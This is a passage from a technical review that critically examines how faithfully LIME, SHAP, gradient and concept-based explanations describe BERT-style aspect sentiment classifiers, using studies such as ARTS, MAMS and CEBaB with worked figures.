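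This inference is reasonable, but the figures don't establish it, because each row describes a different classifier. The one trained without target expressions had to learn to predict from the other opinions, while the full classifier had the target expression as input and may not have needed those other opinions.

The 90.1% figure also includes help from the annotators, who had already matched each opinion to its aspect, so the classifier didn't have to. An empty expression, which leaves the whole sentence masked, is a strong hint that the answer is neutral. Since 3.4% of the test items have an empty expression, this hint could account for up to 3.4 of the 5.5 points by which the target expression alone beat the full sentence. Wagner and Foster suspect a similar effect when all the expressions are masked, since neutral items account for most of that condition's small advantage over seeing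 no words.

The fall to 87.5% is also ambiguous because a classifier that sees only the marked expressions usually can't see the aspect nouns. Nobody could tell from "love" and "leaves much to be desired" which opinion is about the service, except perhaps by guessing from their order. The full classifier can read *service* and may match opinions to aspects much better.

However, averaging over all sentences makes the effect look small, because the two inputs differ only for sentences with several aspects. If those sentences have two aspects each, they supply about 26% of the test items, so a fall of 2.6 points overall would mean a fall of about 10 points among them. The fall should be even larger where the opinions conflict.

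The appendix provides some evidence about the full classifier itself. It lists how often common words were in the top half of each ranking, with separate counts for words inside and outside the target expression. *Great* occurs about 973 times, counting a sentence once for each of its aspects, and 448 of those occurrences are outside the target expression. Many of these 448 are probably praise for something else. The percentages below are calculated from these counts.

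| Word | Gradient, inside target expression | Gradient, outside | LIME, inside target expression | LIME, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *great* | 93% | 90% | 99% | 98% |
| *good* | 92% | 84% | 95% | 96% |
| *not* | 85% | 81% | 92% | 87% |
| *but* | 69% | 74% | 82% | 79% |

Both methods selected *great* almost as often outside the target expression as inside it. If the classifier had kept the opinions separate, a faithful ranking should have favored the target expression. But the selection included the top-ranked half of each sentence's words, which leaves room for most emotional words. The counts also include training sentences and don't show whether an off-target *great* changed the classifier's prediction. A more direct test would keep the classifier unchanged and rewrite only the off-target opinion.

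### Agreement with the human markings

Wagner and Foster also measured how much the rationales overlapped with the human markings, leaving out function words such as *the* and *of*. Selecting every word gave an F1 score of 60.6. LIME and the gradient method beat that only slightly, and not in every run.

Part of the disagreement comes from the fixed length of the rationales. Most human expressions cover less than 30% of the sentence, but about a quarter cover at least half. When Wagner and Foster chose the best possible length for each sentence, the F1 score rose to 81.1 for the gradient method and 84.2 for LIME. They don't report the same calculation for random rankings, which would also score higher if their length were chosen to fit the human expression. The rationales were also much more fragmented. Fewer than 10% of those at half length were a single unbroken span, compared with 82.4%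 of the human expressions.

Many of the extra words were aspect nouns. When *laptop*, *service* and *food* were outside the target expression, the gradient method placed them in the top half 97%, 90% and 76% of the time. LIME selected such words less often. Wagner and Foster suggest that the classifier needs these nouns to find the right opinion. In the earlier example where *friendly* counts only if *waiters* is present, the noun deserves credit for this reason. But a noun might instead carry sentiment by itself, for example if most reviewers who mention a laptop's battery are complaining. Distinguishing these explanations would require masking the nouns but not the opinions, which Wagner and Foster did not do.

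### Informative words and words the model used

Wagner and Foster say that retraining changes how they measure sufficiency and comprehensiveness but not what the two terms mean. Their results cast doubt on this, because the target expressions marked by people gave an accuracy of 90.1%, higher than any rationale from LIME or the gradient method. If sufficiency after retraining measured faithfulness, the best explanation of the classifier would be a set of words marked by people who had never seen it. The test instead measures how well the selected words allow a new classifier to predict the correct label.

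Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the one being explained, but argue that if accuracy falls after removal, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. They also compared each method with a Sobel filter, which detects edges in an image without using the network. The equivalent for reviews would be a ranking from a dictionary of positive and negative words. Wagner and Foster compared LIME and the gradient method only with random words, which a dictionary would probably beat easily. Beating random selection is therefore weak evidence that a method's scores reflect anything about this particular BERT model.

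The test can penalize a faithful explanation because it scores the new classifiers against the correct labels, and the original classifier was wrong on 15.4% of the test items. Suppose the original classifier labels the service in the restaurant sentence "negative" because of *loud*. A faithful rationale has to include *loud*, but if that is the only opinion left, the new classifier will probably miss the correct label, "positive". A rationale with *friendly* would score better even though the original classifier did not use that word. Comparing the new classifier's predictions with the original's would have reduced this problem.

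LIME's success at removal is also ambiguous. In the sentence about great food and reasonable prices, *reasonable* might get a high score only because it could substitute for *great*, like the unused word *nice* in Camburu and colleagues' example. Removing both words would leave a new classifier with nothing to use, so the rationale would look comprehensive even though *reasonable* did not affect the original prediction.

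Retraining also doesn't correct the scores. LIME computed them by running the original classifier on heavily masked sentences, the kind of input that made retraining necessary. LIME's good results suggest that the masking did little damage to its ranking of words on average, but they don't show that its weights describe how the classifier handles intact sentences.

A more serious limitation for mixed reviews is that the absolute values don't show which side a word supports. LIME's original weights had signs, but Wagner and Foster discarded them. Their test couldn't have checked the signs anyway, because masking a word removes it from the new classifier's input regardless of which answer it supported. A method could get the direction of every word wrong and still have the same accuracies.

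The averages also don't show how the methods did on sentences with conflicting opinions, and neither the main results nor the seven appendices report results for those sentences separately. If one test item in twenty had a conflict, a method that failed on all of them would lose at most five points overall, and it could make up the loss on easier sentences. The example rationales in the appendix do include one for a sentence that praises a laptop's features and asks for better speakers.

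In their limitations section, Wagner and Foster address some of the problems, but not the missing signs or conflicting opinions. They say the accuracies also reflect the difficulty of the task, the amount of training data and the learning method, so readers should compare them only with the results for full sentences, random words and other rationales. They averaged over at least 12 runs because masking changes the course of training. They also warn that the figures can't be used to predict how a classifier would do on unmasked or differently masked text.

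The comparison between the two methods is still useful because both rankings came from the same classifiers and the new classifiers had the same number of words. LIME put more of the informative words in its top quarter. Because the test rewards informative words in general, the result is better evidence that LIME can find the relevant parts of a sentence than that its score for any one word can be trusted.

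### LIME and SHAP on aspect models since 2024

Later studies have mostly measured other things. *Local Interpretation of Deep Learning Models for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Lam, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains the predictions of two networks trained on the SemEval restaurant reviews. Both networks separately process the words before the target, the target, and the words after it. The paper's version of LIME replaces words with similar ones of the same part of speech instead of masking them.

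Lam and colleagues measured fidelity, the share of these altered sentences on which LIME's simple model gave the same label as the network. It was 95.6% for one network and 97.6% for the other. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) recommends checking this agreement, since LIME explains a substitute model that may differ from the original. But Lam and colleagues acknowledge that the altered sentences were so similar to the originals that the networks' labels seldom changed. One network labeled an average of 88.1% of the altered sentences positive. When the label hardly ever changes, a simple model can reach high fidelity by repeating it, without identifying which words matter.

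A second method in the study produces counterfactual rules, which state how changing the words should change the label. When Lam and colleagues made those changes, one network gave the label the rule predicted in only 33.7% of cases, and the other in 49.0%. In some of the misses, the label may have changed, but to one the rule didn't predict. Even so, this is a much harder test than fidelity because it checks a claim about what would change the answer.

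In one of their examples, a diner calls the music "very hip" and complains about a subwoofer under the seat in the same sentence. The correct label for the music is positive, but the network predicted negative. LIME's top four words were *system*, *seat*, *hip* and *sound*. Lam and colleagues counted only *hip* as correct, because they compared the words with what four people considered the most important opinions about the target. Yet if the complaint about the sound system caused the mistake, *system*, *seat* and *sound* were the most useful words in the explanation, but nobody tested this by removing them.

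Yeung, Frasincar and van der Knaap similarly examined SHAP in *Explaining a Deep Learning Model for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis Using SHAP*. They computed exact Shapley values for one of the same networks, which uses BERT to turn words into embeddings. One sentence praises a bus boy who noticed a shaking table and stabilized it, but the network wrongly labeled the sentiment toward him as negative, with a probability of 0.582.

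They calculated the scores in two ways. In one, BERT reads the whole sentence first, and SHAP then removes the embeddings of individual words. In the other, SHAP removes words before BERT reads the sentence. These are some of the contributions to the negative label:

| Word | Removed after BERT | Removed before BERT |
|---|---|---|
| *shaking* | +0.009 | +0.064 |
| *the* | +0.057 | +0.035 |
| *my* | −0.021 | +0.024 |
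| *even* | +0.008 | −0.018 |

Both versions use the same network, sentence and Shapley formula, but two of these four words change sign between them. Yeung and colleagues prefer the second version because it makes linguistic sense for *shaking* to be the main negative word. That is an argument from plausibility. A better argument is that BERT's embedding of each word contains information about its neighbors, so when the first version removes *shaking*, traces of it remain in the embeddings of *table* and *was*. Only the second version measures what happens when the word is missing from the text.

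In both versions, most of the negative probability is not attributed to any word. With every word except the target hidden, the network already gave "negative" a probability of 0.498 in the first version and 0.463 in the second. The rest of the sentence added only about 0.08 in the first and 0.12 in the second. A heat map of the words around the target would not show this starting probability.

*Explainable Multilingual Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis for Tourism Using SHAP and LIME* (Pramono, Gernowo and Sofwan, 2026) did test the effect of removing words, though on a much simpler model. It used logistic regressions trained on 2,891 Indonesian and English reviews of tourist sites, with labels for attractions, amenities and accessibility. A logistic regression adds up a weight for each word or fragment of a word, so its coefficients show how it works. SHAP's ten most important features for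 a label typically included about seven of the ten with the largest coefficients. The missing three aren't necessarily errors, since SHAP also takes into account how often a feature occurs.

When the researchers kept only the top ten features, between 72% and 100% of the predictions stayed the same, depending on the label. Some of that stability is easy to achieve, because a model that rarely predicts a label will usually still not predict it when most of the words are gone. Annotators gave the label for neutral comments on accessibility, for example, to fewer than 2% of the reviews. Removing the top ten features lowered the models' raw scores for every label, which is better evidence that those features mattered. Pramono and colleagues do not report separate results for mixed reviews.

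One of the model's errors shows how an aspect noun can influence a prediction without an opinion attached to the noun. The model labelled a review that mentioned "plenty of parking spaces" as negative about accessibility, and the explanation highlighted the words about parking. Complaints about access often mention parking, so the model had learned to treat mentions of parking as complaints.

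## Changing the opinion the model was not asked about

Wagner and Foster's masking results suggested that a BERT aspect classifier also uses opinions about other aspects. A more direct test is to keep the classifier fixed and rewrite the other opinion. For example, changing *loud* to *quiet* shouldn't change the classifier's prediction about the waiters.

Xing, Jin and colleagues (2020) tried this in *Tasty Burgers, Soggy Fries*, using laptop and restaurant reviews from SemEval 2014, an earlier round of the competition that supplied Wagner and Foster's data. They call their edited sentences the Aspect Robustness Test Set (ARTS).

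### Three edits to one sentence

Their example starts with a sentence that praises both burgers and fries. The classifier has to give the sentiment towards the burgers.

| Edit | Sentence | Correct answer for the burgers |
|---|---|---|
| None | Tasty burgers, and crispy fries. | Positive |
| Reverse the target opinion | Terrible burgers, but crispy fries. | Negative |
| Reverse the off-target opinion | Tasty burgers, but soggy fries. | Positive |
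| Add an opposing opinion on another aspect | Tasty burgers, crispy fries, but poorest service ever! | Positive |

A program made the edits. It reversed an opinion by substituting an antonym with the same part of speech or, if there was none, by adding *not*. It also exchanged *and* for *but* where the new opinions required it. If an off-target opinion already opposed the target opinion, the program strengthened it with a word such as *extremely*. The added opinions were one to three phrases taken from other sentences in the dataset.

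Two native speakers checked every edited sentence. They accepted about 92% as fluent and 94% to 95% as having the intended sentiments, and corrected the rest. One faulty edit changed the word for a laptop's weight from *light* to *dark*.

### Accuracy before and after

Xing and colleagues tested nine models they had trained on the ordinary SemEval sentences. The first five in the table don't use BERT. BERT-PT had extra training on Amazon and Yelp reviews, and CapsBERT adds layers to BERT. BERT-Sent is a control that receives the sentence but not the aspect, so its prediction can't depend on whether the question is about the burgers or the fries.

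The "all versions" columns show the Aspect Robustness Score, which counts an original sentence as correct only if the model is right about that sentence and every edited version of it. The other columns compare accuracy on the original sentences with accuracy on one kind of edit. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Laptops, all versions | Restaurants, all versions | Restaurants, target reversed | Restaurants, off-target reversed | Restaurants, opinion added |
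|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemNet | 64.4 → 16.9 | 75.2 → 21.5 | 80.7 → 27.5 | 84.5 → 73.7 | 75.2 → 60.7 |
| GatedCNN | 65.7 → 10.3 | 77.0 → 13.1 | 85.1 → 23.2 | 88.1 → 73.0 | 77.0 → 54.9 |
| AttLSTM | 67.6 → 9.9 | 76.0 → 14.6 | 83.0 → 29.0 | 86.3 → 61.3 | 76.0 → 52.3 |
| TD-LSTM | 68.0 → 22.6 | 78.1 → 30.2 | 85.3 → 35.0 | 88.5 → 75.7 | 78.1 → 70.2 |
| GCN | 72.4 → 19.9 | 77.9 → 24.7 | 86.8 → 35.6 | 88.5 → 79.5 | 77.9 → 65.0 |
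| CapsBERT | 77.1 → 25.9 | 83.5 → 55.4 | 89.5 → 71.9 | 91.0 → 74.6 | 83.5 → 77.9 |
| BERT | 77.6 → 50.9 | 83.0 → 54.8 | 90.1 → 63.0 | 91.4 → 83.3 | 83.0 → 79.2 |
| BERT-PT | 78.5 → 53.3 | 86.7 → 59.3 | 92.2 → 72.8 | 92.6 → 81.8 | 86.7 → 80.3 |
| BERT-Sent | 73.0 → 17.4 | 80.6 → 10.9 | 89.6 → 44.8 | 89.9 → 57.2 | 80.6 → 30.9 |

The drop in accuracy of up to 69.73 points that Xing and colleagues emphasize is for BERT-Sent, which had no way of answering questions about a particular aspect. The "all versions" columns also exaggerate the decline, because they compare accuracy on one sentence with the share of cases where the model gets every version right, and there can be as many as four versions. A model that was right 90% of the time on each of four versions, with independent errors, would score 66%.

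The off-target reversals are the best evidence about words such as *loud*, because the correct answer stays the same. BERT's accuracy on these restaurant sentences fell from 91.4% to 83.3%, so the edit must have turned a right answer into a wrong one in at least 8.1% of them. On laptops, its accuracy fell from 93.3% to 71.9%. These figures count only changed labels, so they would miss a case where the soggy fries lowered the probability of "positive" from 0.99 to 0.60. But many of the edits also changed *and* to *but*, so the off-target opinion may not explain the whole drop.

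A small fall in this column doesn't prove that a model can tell the target opinion from the others. On laptops, MemNet lost only 3 points when the off-target opinions changed, but it was right in only 28.3% of cases when the target opinion changed. A model that gave the same answer to almost any version of a sentence would produce this pattern. This is a good reason to require correct answers to all the edits, even though that score is hard to compare with ordinary accuracy.

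BERT's accuracy on restaurant reviews fell further, to 76.6%, when Xing and colleagues combined two of the edits, reversing the off-target opinions and adding new ones.

### How ordinary test sets hide the fault

BERT-Sent correctly classified 80.6% of the original restaurant sentences, only 2.4 points less than the BERT model that was given the aspect. It did so well because the target and any other aspects had the same sentiment in 79.6% of the restaurant test items (83.9% for laptops). In such sentences, a word about another aspect, such as *crispy*, also indicates the right sentiment for the burgers.

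A year earlier, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2019) built a dataset without this shortcut in *A Challenge Dataset and Effective Models for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*. Three researchers labelled sentences from New York restaurant reviews and kept only those with at least two aspects that differed in sentiment. The main version of the dataset, called Multi-Aspect Multi-Sentiment (MAMS), has 13,854 items, with an average of 2.62 aspects per sentence.

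A convolutional network that ignored the aspect was right 75.9% of the time on the SemEval restaurant sentences but only 52.7% on MAMS. If a sentence has two aspects with different sentiments, a model that gives one answer for the whole sentence can be right about only one of them. BERT, which received the aspect, scored 84.5% on SemEval and 82.2% on MAMS.

Some MAMS sentences combine praise or complaint with a neutral mention instead of with each other, and 607 of the 1,336 test items are neutral. A good score on MAMS therefore shows that a model can match sentiments to aspects, but not necessarily when a sentence contains both praise and complaint.

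When Xing and colleagues trained BERT on MAMS, its Aspect Robustness Score on their edited SemEval restaurant sentences rose from 54.8% to 62.8%. Adding edited sentences to the SemEval training data raised it further, to 74.8%. However, the same program produced the training and test edits, so the model may partly have learned patterns specific to that program, such as irrelevant opinions coming at the end.

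### Results up to 2026

Newer models still do worse on the edited sentences. Du, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GHI*, extended DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, with a network that groups related words. Their model correctly classified 91.0% of the ordinary restaurant sentences and 86.1% of the ordinary laptop sentences. On ARTS, which contains the edited sentences, its accuracy was 81.1% for restaurants and 76.1% for laptops, compared with 75.0% and 67.7% for plain DeBERTa.

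These figures are not comparable with the Aspect Robustness Scores of 2020, because Du and colleagues counted each version of a sentence separately. Their test set also includes the original sentences, which raise the average. If the new model did as well on the originals as in its ordinary test, its accuracy on the edited sentences alone was about 76% for restaurants and 71% for laptops.

Progress on MAMS has been slow. Jiang and colleagues' best model scored 83.4% in 2019. The new model scores 85.0%, and the highest figure in Du and colleagues' comparison is 85.6%.

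All the models in these two comparisons are fine-tuned encoders, much smaller than current large language models. Du and colleagues also test GPT-3 and an 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5, but only on sentences without explicit opinion words. These results therefore don't show how a large language model of 2025 or 2026 would respond to the complaint about soggy fries.

### What the edits imply for word scores

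Xing and colleagues' method provides a check on word scores, although they did not compute any themselves. Suppose an aspect model rates the service in "The music was loud but the waiters were friendly" as negative, and changing *loud* to *quiet* makes the rating positive. The complaint about the music then affected the service rating. If a heat map leaves *loud* blank, a reader who concludes that the complaint made no difference will be wrong, even if the heat map looks sensible.

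What the scores themselves have to satisfy depends on the method. For occlusion, the relation is exact. Let $x_{\text{loud}}$ and $x_{\text{quiet}}$ be the two sentences, which become identical when the opinion about the music is masked. The masked text cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other:

$$\phi_{\text{loud}} - \phi_{\text{quiet}} = f(x_{\text{loud}}) - f(x_{\text{quiet}})$$

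If the probability of good service is 0.4 with *loud* and 0.9 with *quiet*, the two words' scores must differ by 0.5, so at most one can be zero. If the probability is also 0.4 with the word masked, *loud* scores 0 and *quiet* scores +0.5. The zero for *loud* correctly describes the effect of deleting the word, but it would be wrong as an estimate of the effect of praising the music instead. An engineer can check for this by running the model on all three texts, whereas explaining only the original sentence could miss it.

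### Rewarding a model for the right gradients

Some researchers have tried to make models concentrate on the target opinion by using attribution scores during training. Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Model Where to Attend*, start with an aspect classifier based on BERT and compute gradient times input for each word. They ignore the sign and divide by the total, which gives each word a share $\alpha_t$ of the attribution. A second term in the training loss then rewards the model for putting a larger share on words that people have marked as opinions about the target:

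$$\alpha_t = \frac{|g_t \cdot e_t|}{\sum_j |g_j \cdot e_j|}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} - \lambda \sum_{t \in O} \alpha_t$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient for word $t$, $O$ is the set of marked words, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ is the ordinary classification loss. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.01, so even a perfect heat map lowers the loss by only 0.01.

Cheng and colleagues tested the scores in two ways that involve the model's behaviour. They deleted the top-ranked words, up to five, and measured the average fall in accuracy. They also ran the model on the top five words alone. These are the results for the SemEval 2014 restaurant sentences, in percentage points and percent:

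| Training sentences with marked opinion words | Fall in accuracy after deleting top words | Accuracy with only the top five words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.95 | 56.87 |
| 10% | 11.13 | 69.18 |
| All | 20.47 | 76.12 |

The deletion results are evidence that the highest-ranked words mattered more to the trained model. Unlike Wagner and Foster, who retrained the model, Cheng and colleagues ran the same one each time. Both studies scored the model's answers against the correct labels, though, which can penalize a faithful explanation of a wrong answer.

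They also tested plausibility by measuring how highly the scores ranked the marked opinion words, but they presented this as a test of faithfulness. The model's training had directly rewarded ranking those words highly.

The results on edited sentences like those in ARTS are more relevant. Accuracy rose from 62.4% to 66.0% on 2014 restaurant sentences with reversed off-target opinions, and from 64.8% to 67.1% on those with added opinions. On the other three datasets, it rose by 1.4 to 2.3 points for reversed opinions and by 3.5 to 9.2 points for added ones. The training seems to have made the model somewhat less dependent on off-target opinions, but the model still got about a third of the edited 2014 restaurant sentences wrong.

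### Using attributions to make better classifiers

Wu, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *A Novel Counterfactual Data Augmentation Method for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, use attributions to choose which words to rewrite when creating new training sentences. They train a classifier and compute integrated gradients, using a baseline that keeps the aspect and replaces the other words with padding. They then mask the highest-scoring third of the text, and T5, a language model that can fill in missing text, replaces it. A temporary phrase such as "which is great!" steers T5 towards the opposite sentiment. The original classifier helps decide the new sentence's label.

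With the added sentences, accuracy rose from 84.7% to 89.2% on restaurants, from 76.9% to 83.9% on laptops and from 83.6% to 85.3% on MAMS. Some of this gain may have come from changing the loss function to give more weight to rare labels. In another comparison, which used the ordinary loss and listed the same starting accuracies, accuracy rose only to 86.7% on restaurants and 77.8% on laptops.

The attributions contributed less. Masking random words instead gave accuracies of 88.0%, 82.3% and 85.2% on the three datasets, so integrated gradients added only about 0.2 points on MAMS, where finding the right opinion should matter most. Wu and colleagues measured accuracy and showed some examples, but did not test whether the scores were faithful or whether the new classifier relied less on off-target words.

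One of their examples suggests that it might not. The original sentence praises the food and the size of the portions, and the target is *portions*. The rewritten version makes the portions small, but it also calls the food "out of order" and mixes up the part about the prices. Xing and colleagues changed one opinion and kept the others so that a model couldn't use one opinion to predict another. In this example, the opinions about food and portions change together, which could strengthen the association that causes the problem. The original classifier may also pass on its reliance on off-target words when it labels the new sentences.

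Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Multi-granularity Attribution Network for Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis*, make attribution scores part of the classifier. Their model passes BERT's output through two more attention layers and computes integrated gradients for the words at each layer. It removes the signs, keeps only the largest values among each word's dimensions, and combines the single-word scores with averages over phrases. The combined scores weight the grammatical links between words in a second network, which helps make the final prediction.

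The model scored 87.6% on restaurants, 82.3% on laptops and 85.6% on MAMS. An ordinary BERT classifier scored 84.5%, 79.0% and 80.1%, and the model without its attribution component scored 86.3%, 80.9% and 83.8%. Chen and colleagues also tested ChatGPT, which scored 84.6% on restaurants and 78.2% on laptops after seeing a few examples. They did not run ChatGPT on MAMS or on edited sentences.

Their evidence about explanations is a heat map of "The price is reasonable although the service is poor". When the question is about the service, the score of *poor* rises from 0.64 at the first layer to 0.73 at the second, while *reasonable* falls from 0.24 to 0.10. These changes look right, but nobody deleted or reversed *reasonable* to see whether the prediction changed. Also, the scores explain the output of the attention layers, while the final prediction comes from a classifier that combines that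 output with the second network's. A word with a low score can therefore still influence the prediction.

### Better reasons or better-looking scores

Training a model to produce explanations that look good could stop them from reflecting how it makes its predictions. Cheng and colleagues themselves cite earlier findings that gradients are easy to manipulate. A model could satisfy their training term without improving, as a small example shows.

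Take the earlier model of the service score, now with the loudness dial $\ell$ in it: $s = F - 0.4\,g(\ell)$. If $g(\ell) = \ell$, gradient times input again gives *friendly* +1 and *loud* −0.4, so *friendly* has 71% of the attribution. There are two ways for training to raise that to 100%:

- The coefficient 0.4 could fall to zero, so that the music no longer affects the service score.
- The function $g$ could rise to 1 by $\ell = 0.5$ and stay flat after that, so that the gradient at *loud* is zero.

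Both changes produce the same perfect heat map and earn the same reward. But in the flat version, deleting *loud* still raises the service score by 0.4, as it did before training. Integrated gradients would show this, because it still gives *loud* a score of −0.4.

The reply to the objection is that the gradients and the predictions depend on the same parameters, so changing one can also change the other. Cheng and colleagues' results give this some support. If training had only flattened the gradients, there would be no obvious reason for the model to do better when the off-target opinions were reversed. In the 2014 restaurant data, the gain was 3.6 points on the reversed sentences and 1.3 points on ordinary ones, so a general improvement in accuracy probably doesn't explain the whole gain on the reversed sentences.

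But attribution to the right words could still have increased much more than the model's reliance on them. The test with only the top five words can't show whether this happened, because it removes the low-ranked off-target opinions and so doesn't measure their effect in the full sentence. The deletion test doesn't measure that effect either, because it removes only highly ranked words.

A better test would reverse each off-target opinion and record the change in the model's probabilities, before and after the special training. If the attribution to off-target words fell by 80% and the effect of the reversals fell by a similar amount, the training would have made the model rely less on those words. If the attribution fell but the effect stayed the same, the training would only have made the heat maps look better. Researchers could also train a copy of the model to concentrate its gradients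 on randomly chosen words. If that copy kept its accuracy and responded to the reversals as the original does, its heat maps would be false, which would show that the same training term could also produce false heat maps that look sensible.

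## Restaurant reviews rewritten one aspect at a time

Xing and colleagues checked whether an aspect model still gave the right answer after an edit. Testing a numerical explanation of an overall rating also requires measuring how far the output moved. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) built a dataset, *CEBaB*, for this purpose. They took 2,299 restaurant reviews from OpenTable, a booking website, and paid crowdworkers to rewrite them. Each edit had to change the opinion on one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) and leave everything else alone. Including the originals, the dataset has 15,089 texts.

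For example, the short mixed review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" gets four stars out of five. Removing the lobster leaves "Excellent decor, but rude waiter", which gets three stars. Changing the praise for the lobster to a complaint gives "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter", which gets two.

| Aspect | Opinion in the original | Stars after removing it | Stars after reversing it |
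|---|---|---|---|
| Food | Praise | 3 | 2 |
| Ambiance | Praise | 3 | 3 |
| Service | Complaint | 5 | 5 |

The original review doesn't mention noise. Adding praise for the music leaves the rating at four stars, and adding a complaint about noise lowers it to three.

Five crowdworkers labelled each aspect of every real text as positive, negative or unknown (no opinion expressed), and five gave the whole text a star rating. In 99% of the edits, the majority label matched the editor's instructions. Abraham and colleagues then trained several overall-rating models, including BERT, on 1,755 texts. They used only one version of each review, so that a model couldn't learn the effects of the edits by comparing versions.

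### The size and direction of an effect

If $x$ is a review, $x'$ is the same review with one aspect edited, and $f$ is the model, the effect of the edit is

$$\widehat{\text{ICaCE}}_f(x, x') = f(x') - f(x)$$

The abbreviation stands for individual causal concept effect, where a concept is one of the four aspects. The output $f(x)$ is a list of five probabilities, one for each star rating, so the effect is also a list of five numbers. An explanation method $E$ has to estimate this list from the original review without seeing the edit. Its error is the average distance between its estimates and the real effects over the set $D$ of edited pairs:

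$$\text{error}(E) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,\,x') \in D} \text{Dist}\big(\,f(x') - f(x),\; E(x, C \to c')\,\big)$$

Here $C \to c'$ is the edit that gives aspect $C$ the new label $c'$. Abraham and colleagues use three distances. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance between the two lists. Cosine distance compares only their directions as vectors, and runs from 0 for the same direction to 2 for opposite directions. The norm difference compares only their vector lengths.

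Suppose an edit moves 0.5 of the probability from four stars to two. If an explanation predicts a shift of 0.25 in the same direction, its cosine distance is 0, and its L2 distance and norm difference are both 0.35. If it predicts a shift of 0.5 in the wrong direction, from two stars to four, its norm difference is 0, although its cosine distance is 2 and its L2 distance is 1.41. The norm difference alone is therefore of little use for a mixed review, where the sign of the effect matters.

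### Removing praise and reversing it

A word score measured against a masked baseline can at best predict the effect of removing the praise for the lobster. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP run the model on copies of the review with words missing, and integrated gradients runs it on blends of the review and the masked text. None of these inputs contains *terrible*, so the scores can't depend on how the model treats that word. In the example, removing the praise for either the lobster or the decor lowers the rating by one star. Reversing the praise for the lobster lowers it by two stars, but reversing the praise for the decor still lowers it by only one. A heat map that gives the two equal scores would not show this difference.

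*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) puts several common tests of faithfulness in the same mathematical form. Faithfulness correlation replaces selected inputs with baseline values, comprehensiveness deletes selected words, and sufficiency keeps only the selected words. These tests have the same limitation, since an explanation could do well on all three and still be a poor guide to what the model would do if the diner had held the opposite opinion.

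One way around this is to use the edited review as the baseline. If the words of the two texts line up, completeness makes integrated gradients sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, which is the effect of the edit with its sign changed. But someone has to write the edited review first, and running the model on it then gives the effect directly. The scores can only help divide that effect among the words.

The two kinds of edit can have very different average effects on BERT's ratings. The figures below are average changes, in stars, in BERT's most probable rating.

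| Aspect | Complaint becomes praise: human ratings | Complaint becomes praise: BERT | Complaint removed: BERT | Praise removed: BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | +1.84 | +1.90 | +1.00 | −0.82 |
| Service | +0.98 | +1.42 | +0.89 | −0.45 |
| Ambiance | +0.93 | +1.27 | +0.79 | −0.50 |
| Noise | +0.72 | +0.75 | +0.44 | −0.23 |

Removing praise for the service lowers BERT's rating by 0.45 stars on average, but turning the praise into a complaint lowers it by 1.42, more than three times as much. Turning a complaint about the service into praise has only 1.6 times the effect of removing the complaint. So no fixed multiplier would convert a removal score into a reversal score, even for one aspect.

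### Whose effect an explanation should report

On average, human raters gave a review 0.98 more stars when its complaint about the service became praise, while BERT's rating rose by 1.42. A faithful explanation of BERT has to report the 1.42-star effect. Someone who thinks service deserves less weight may find 0.98 more sensible, but that is the effect on human raters, not on BERT. Reporting it would also hide a possible fault in BERT, which seems to give service about 45% more weight than people do.

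Part of the gap between the human average of 0.98 and BERT's 1.42 for service could come from the choice of reviews, so the two figures are weaker evidence of a fault than they appear. If every review existed in a negative, an unknown and a positive version, the change from negative to unknown plus the change from unknown to positive would equal the whole change from negative to positive. BERT's averages come close, at 0.89 + 0.45 = 1.34 against 1.42, but the human averages don't, at 0.91 + 0.53 = 1.44 against 0.98. Each average covers a different set of pairs. The human figures also pool the training, development and test reviews, whereas Abraham and colleagues don't state which reviews they used for BERT's. Comparing BERT with the human raters on the same pairs would show how much of the gap comes from the choice of reviews.

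### Why a similar review was hard to beat

Abraham and colleagues compared six explanation methods with a simple baseline. To estimate how the model's output would change if the waiter had been friendly, the baseline picks another real review that praises the food, ambiance and service and doesn't mention noise. It runs the model on that review and subtracts the output for the original. The table gives the errors for BERT.

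| Method | How it estimates the effect | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar review | Runs the model on another review with the desired labels | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | Predicts the model's output from the four aspect labels, then changes one label | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| CONEXP | Compares the average outputs for reviews with the old and new labels | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
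| INLP | Projects the aspect out of the model's internal representation | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| CausaLM | Retrains the representation to leave out the aspect | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| TCAV | Measures the output's sensitivity along an internal direction for the aspect | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | Divides the output among the aspects with Shapley values | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Random guess | Subtracts one random list of probabilities from another | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

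Only S-Learner clearly beat the similar-review baseline, and only on L2. INLP's small leads on L2 and cosine distance are within the variation between training runs. No method matched the baseline on the norm difference.

Abraham and colleagues attribute much of this to the information each method receives. The similar-review baseline and S-Learner receive the new label and use a classifier's predictions for the other aspects. TCAV, ConceptSHAP, INLP and CausaLM don't receive the new label, so they give the same estimate for removing the lobster as for reversing the praise. INLP and CausaLM estimate only removal. That could be why INLP does well on direction but badly on size, since removing a complaint and turning it into praise usually move the rating in the same direction but by different amounts. Word scores with a masked baseline would probably show the same pattern of errors.

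TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors, has a more basic problem. Its score for star rating $k$ is

$$\text{TCAV}_k(C; x) = \nabla f_k(h) \cdot v_C$$

where $h$ is the model's internal representation of the review and $v_C$ is a direction that stands for the aspect. To find $v_C$ for service, Abraham and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate reviews that mention the service from reviews that don't. Reviews that praise the service and reviews that criticize it were on the same side, so there is no reason why moving along $v_C$ should raise the rating rather than lower it. The length of a gradient has a similar defect as a word score.

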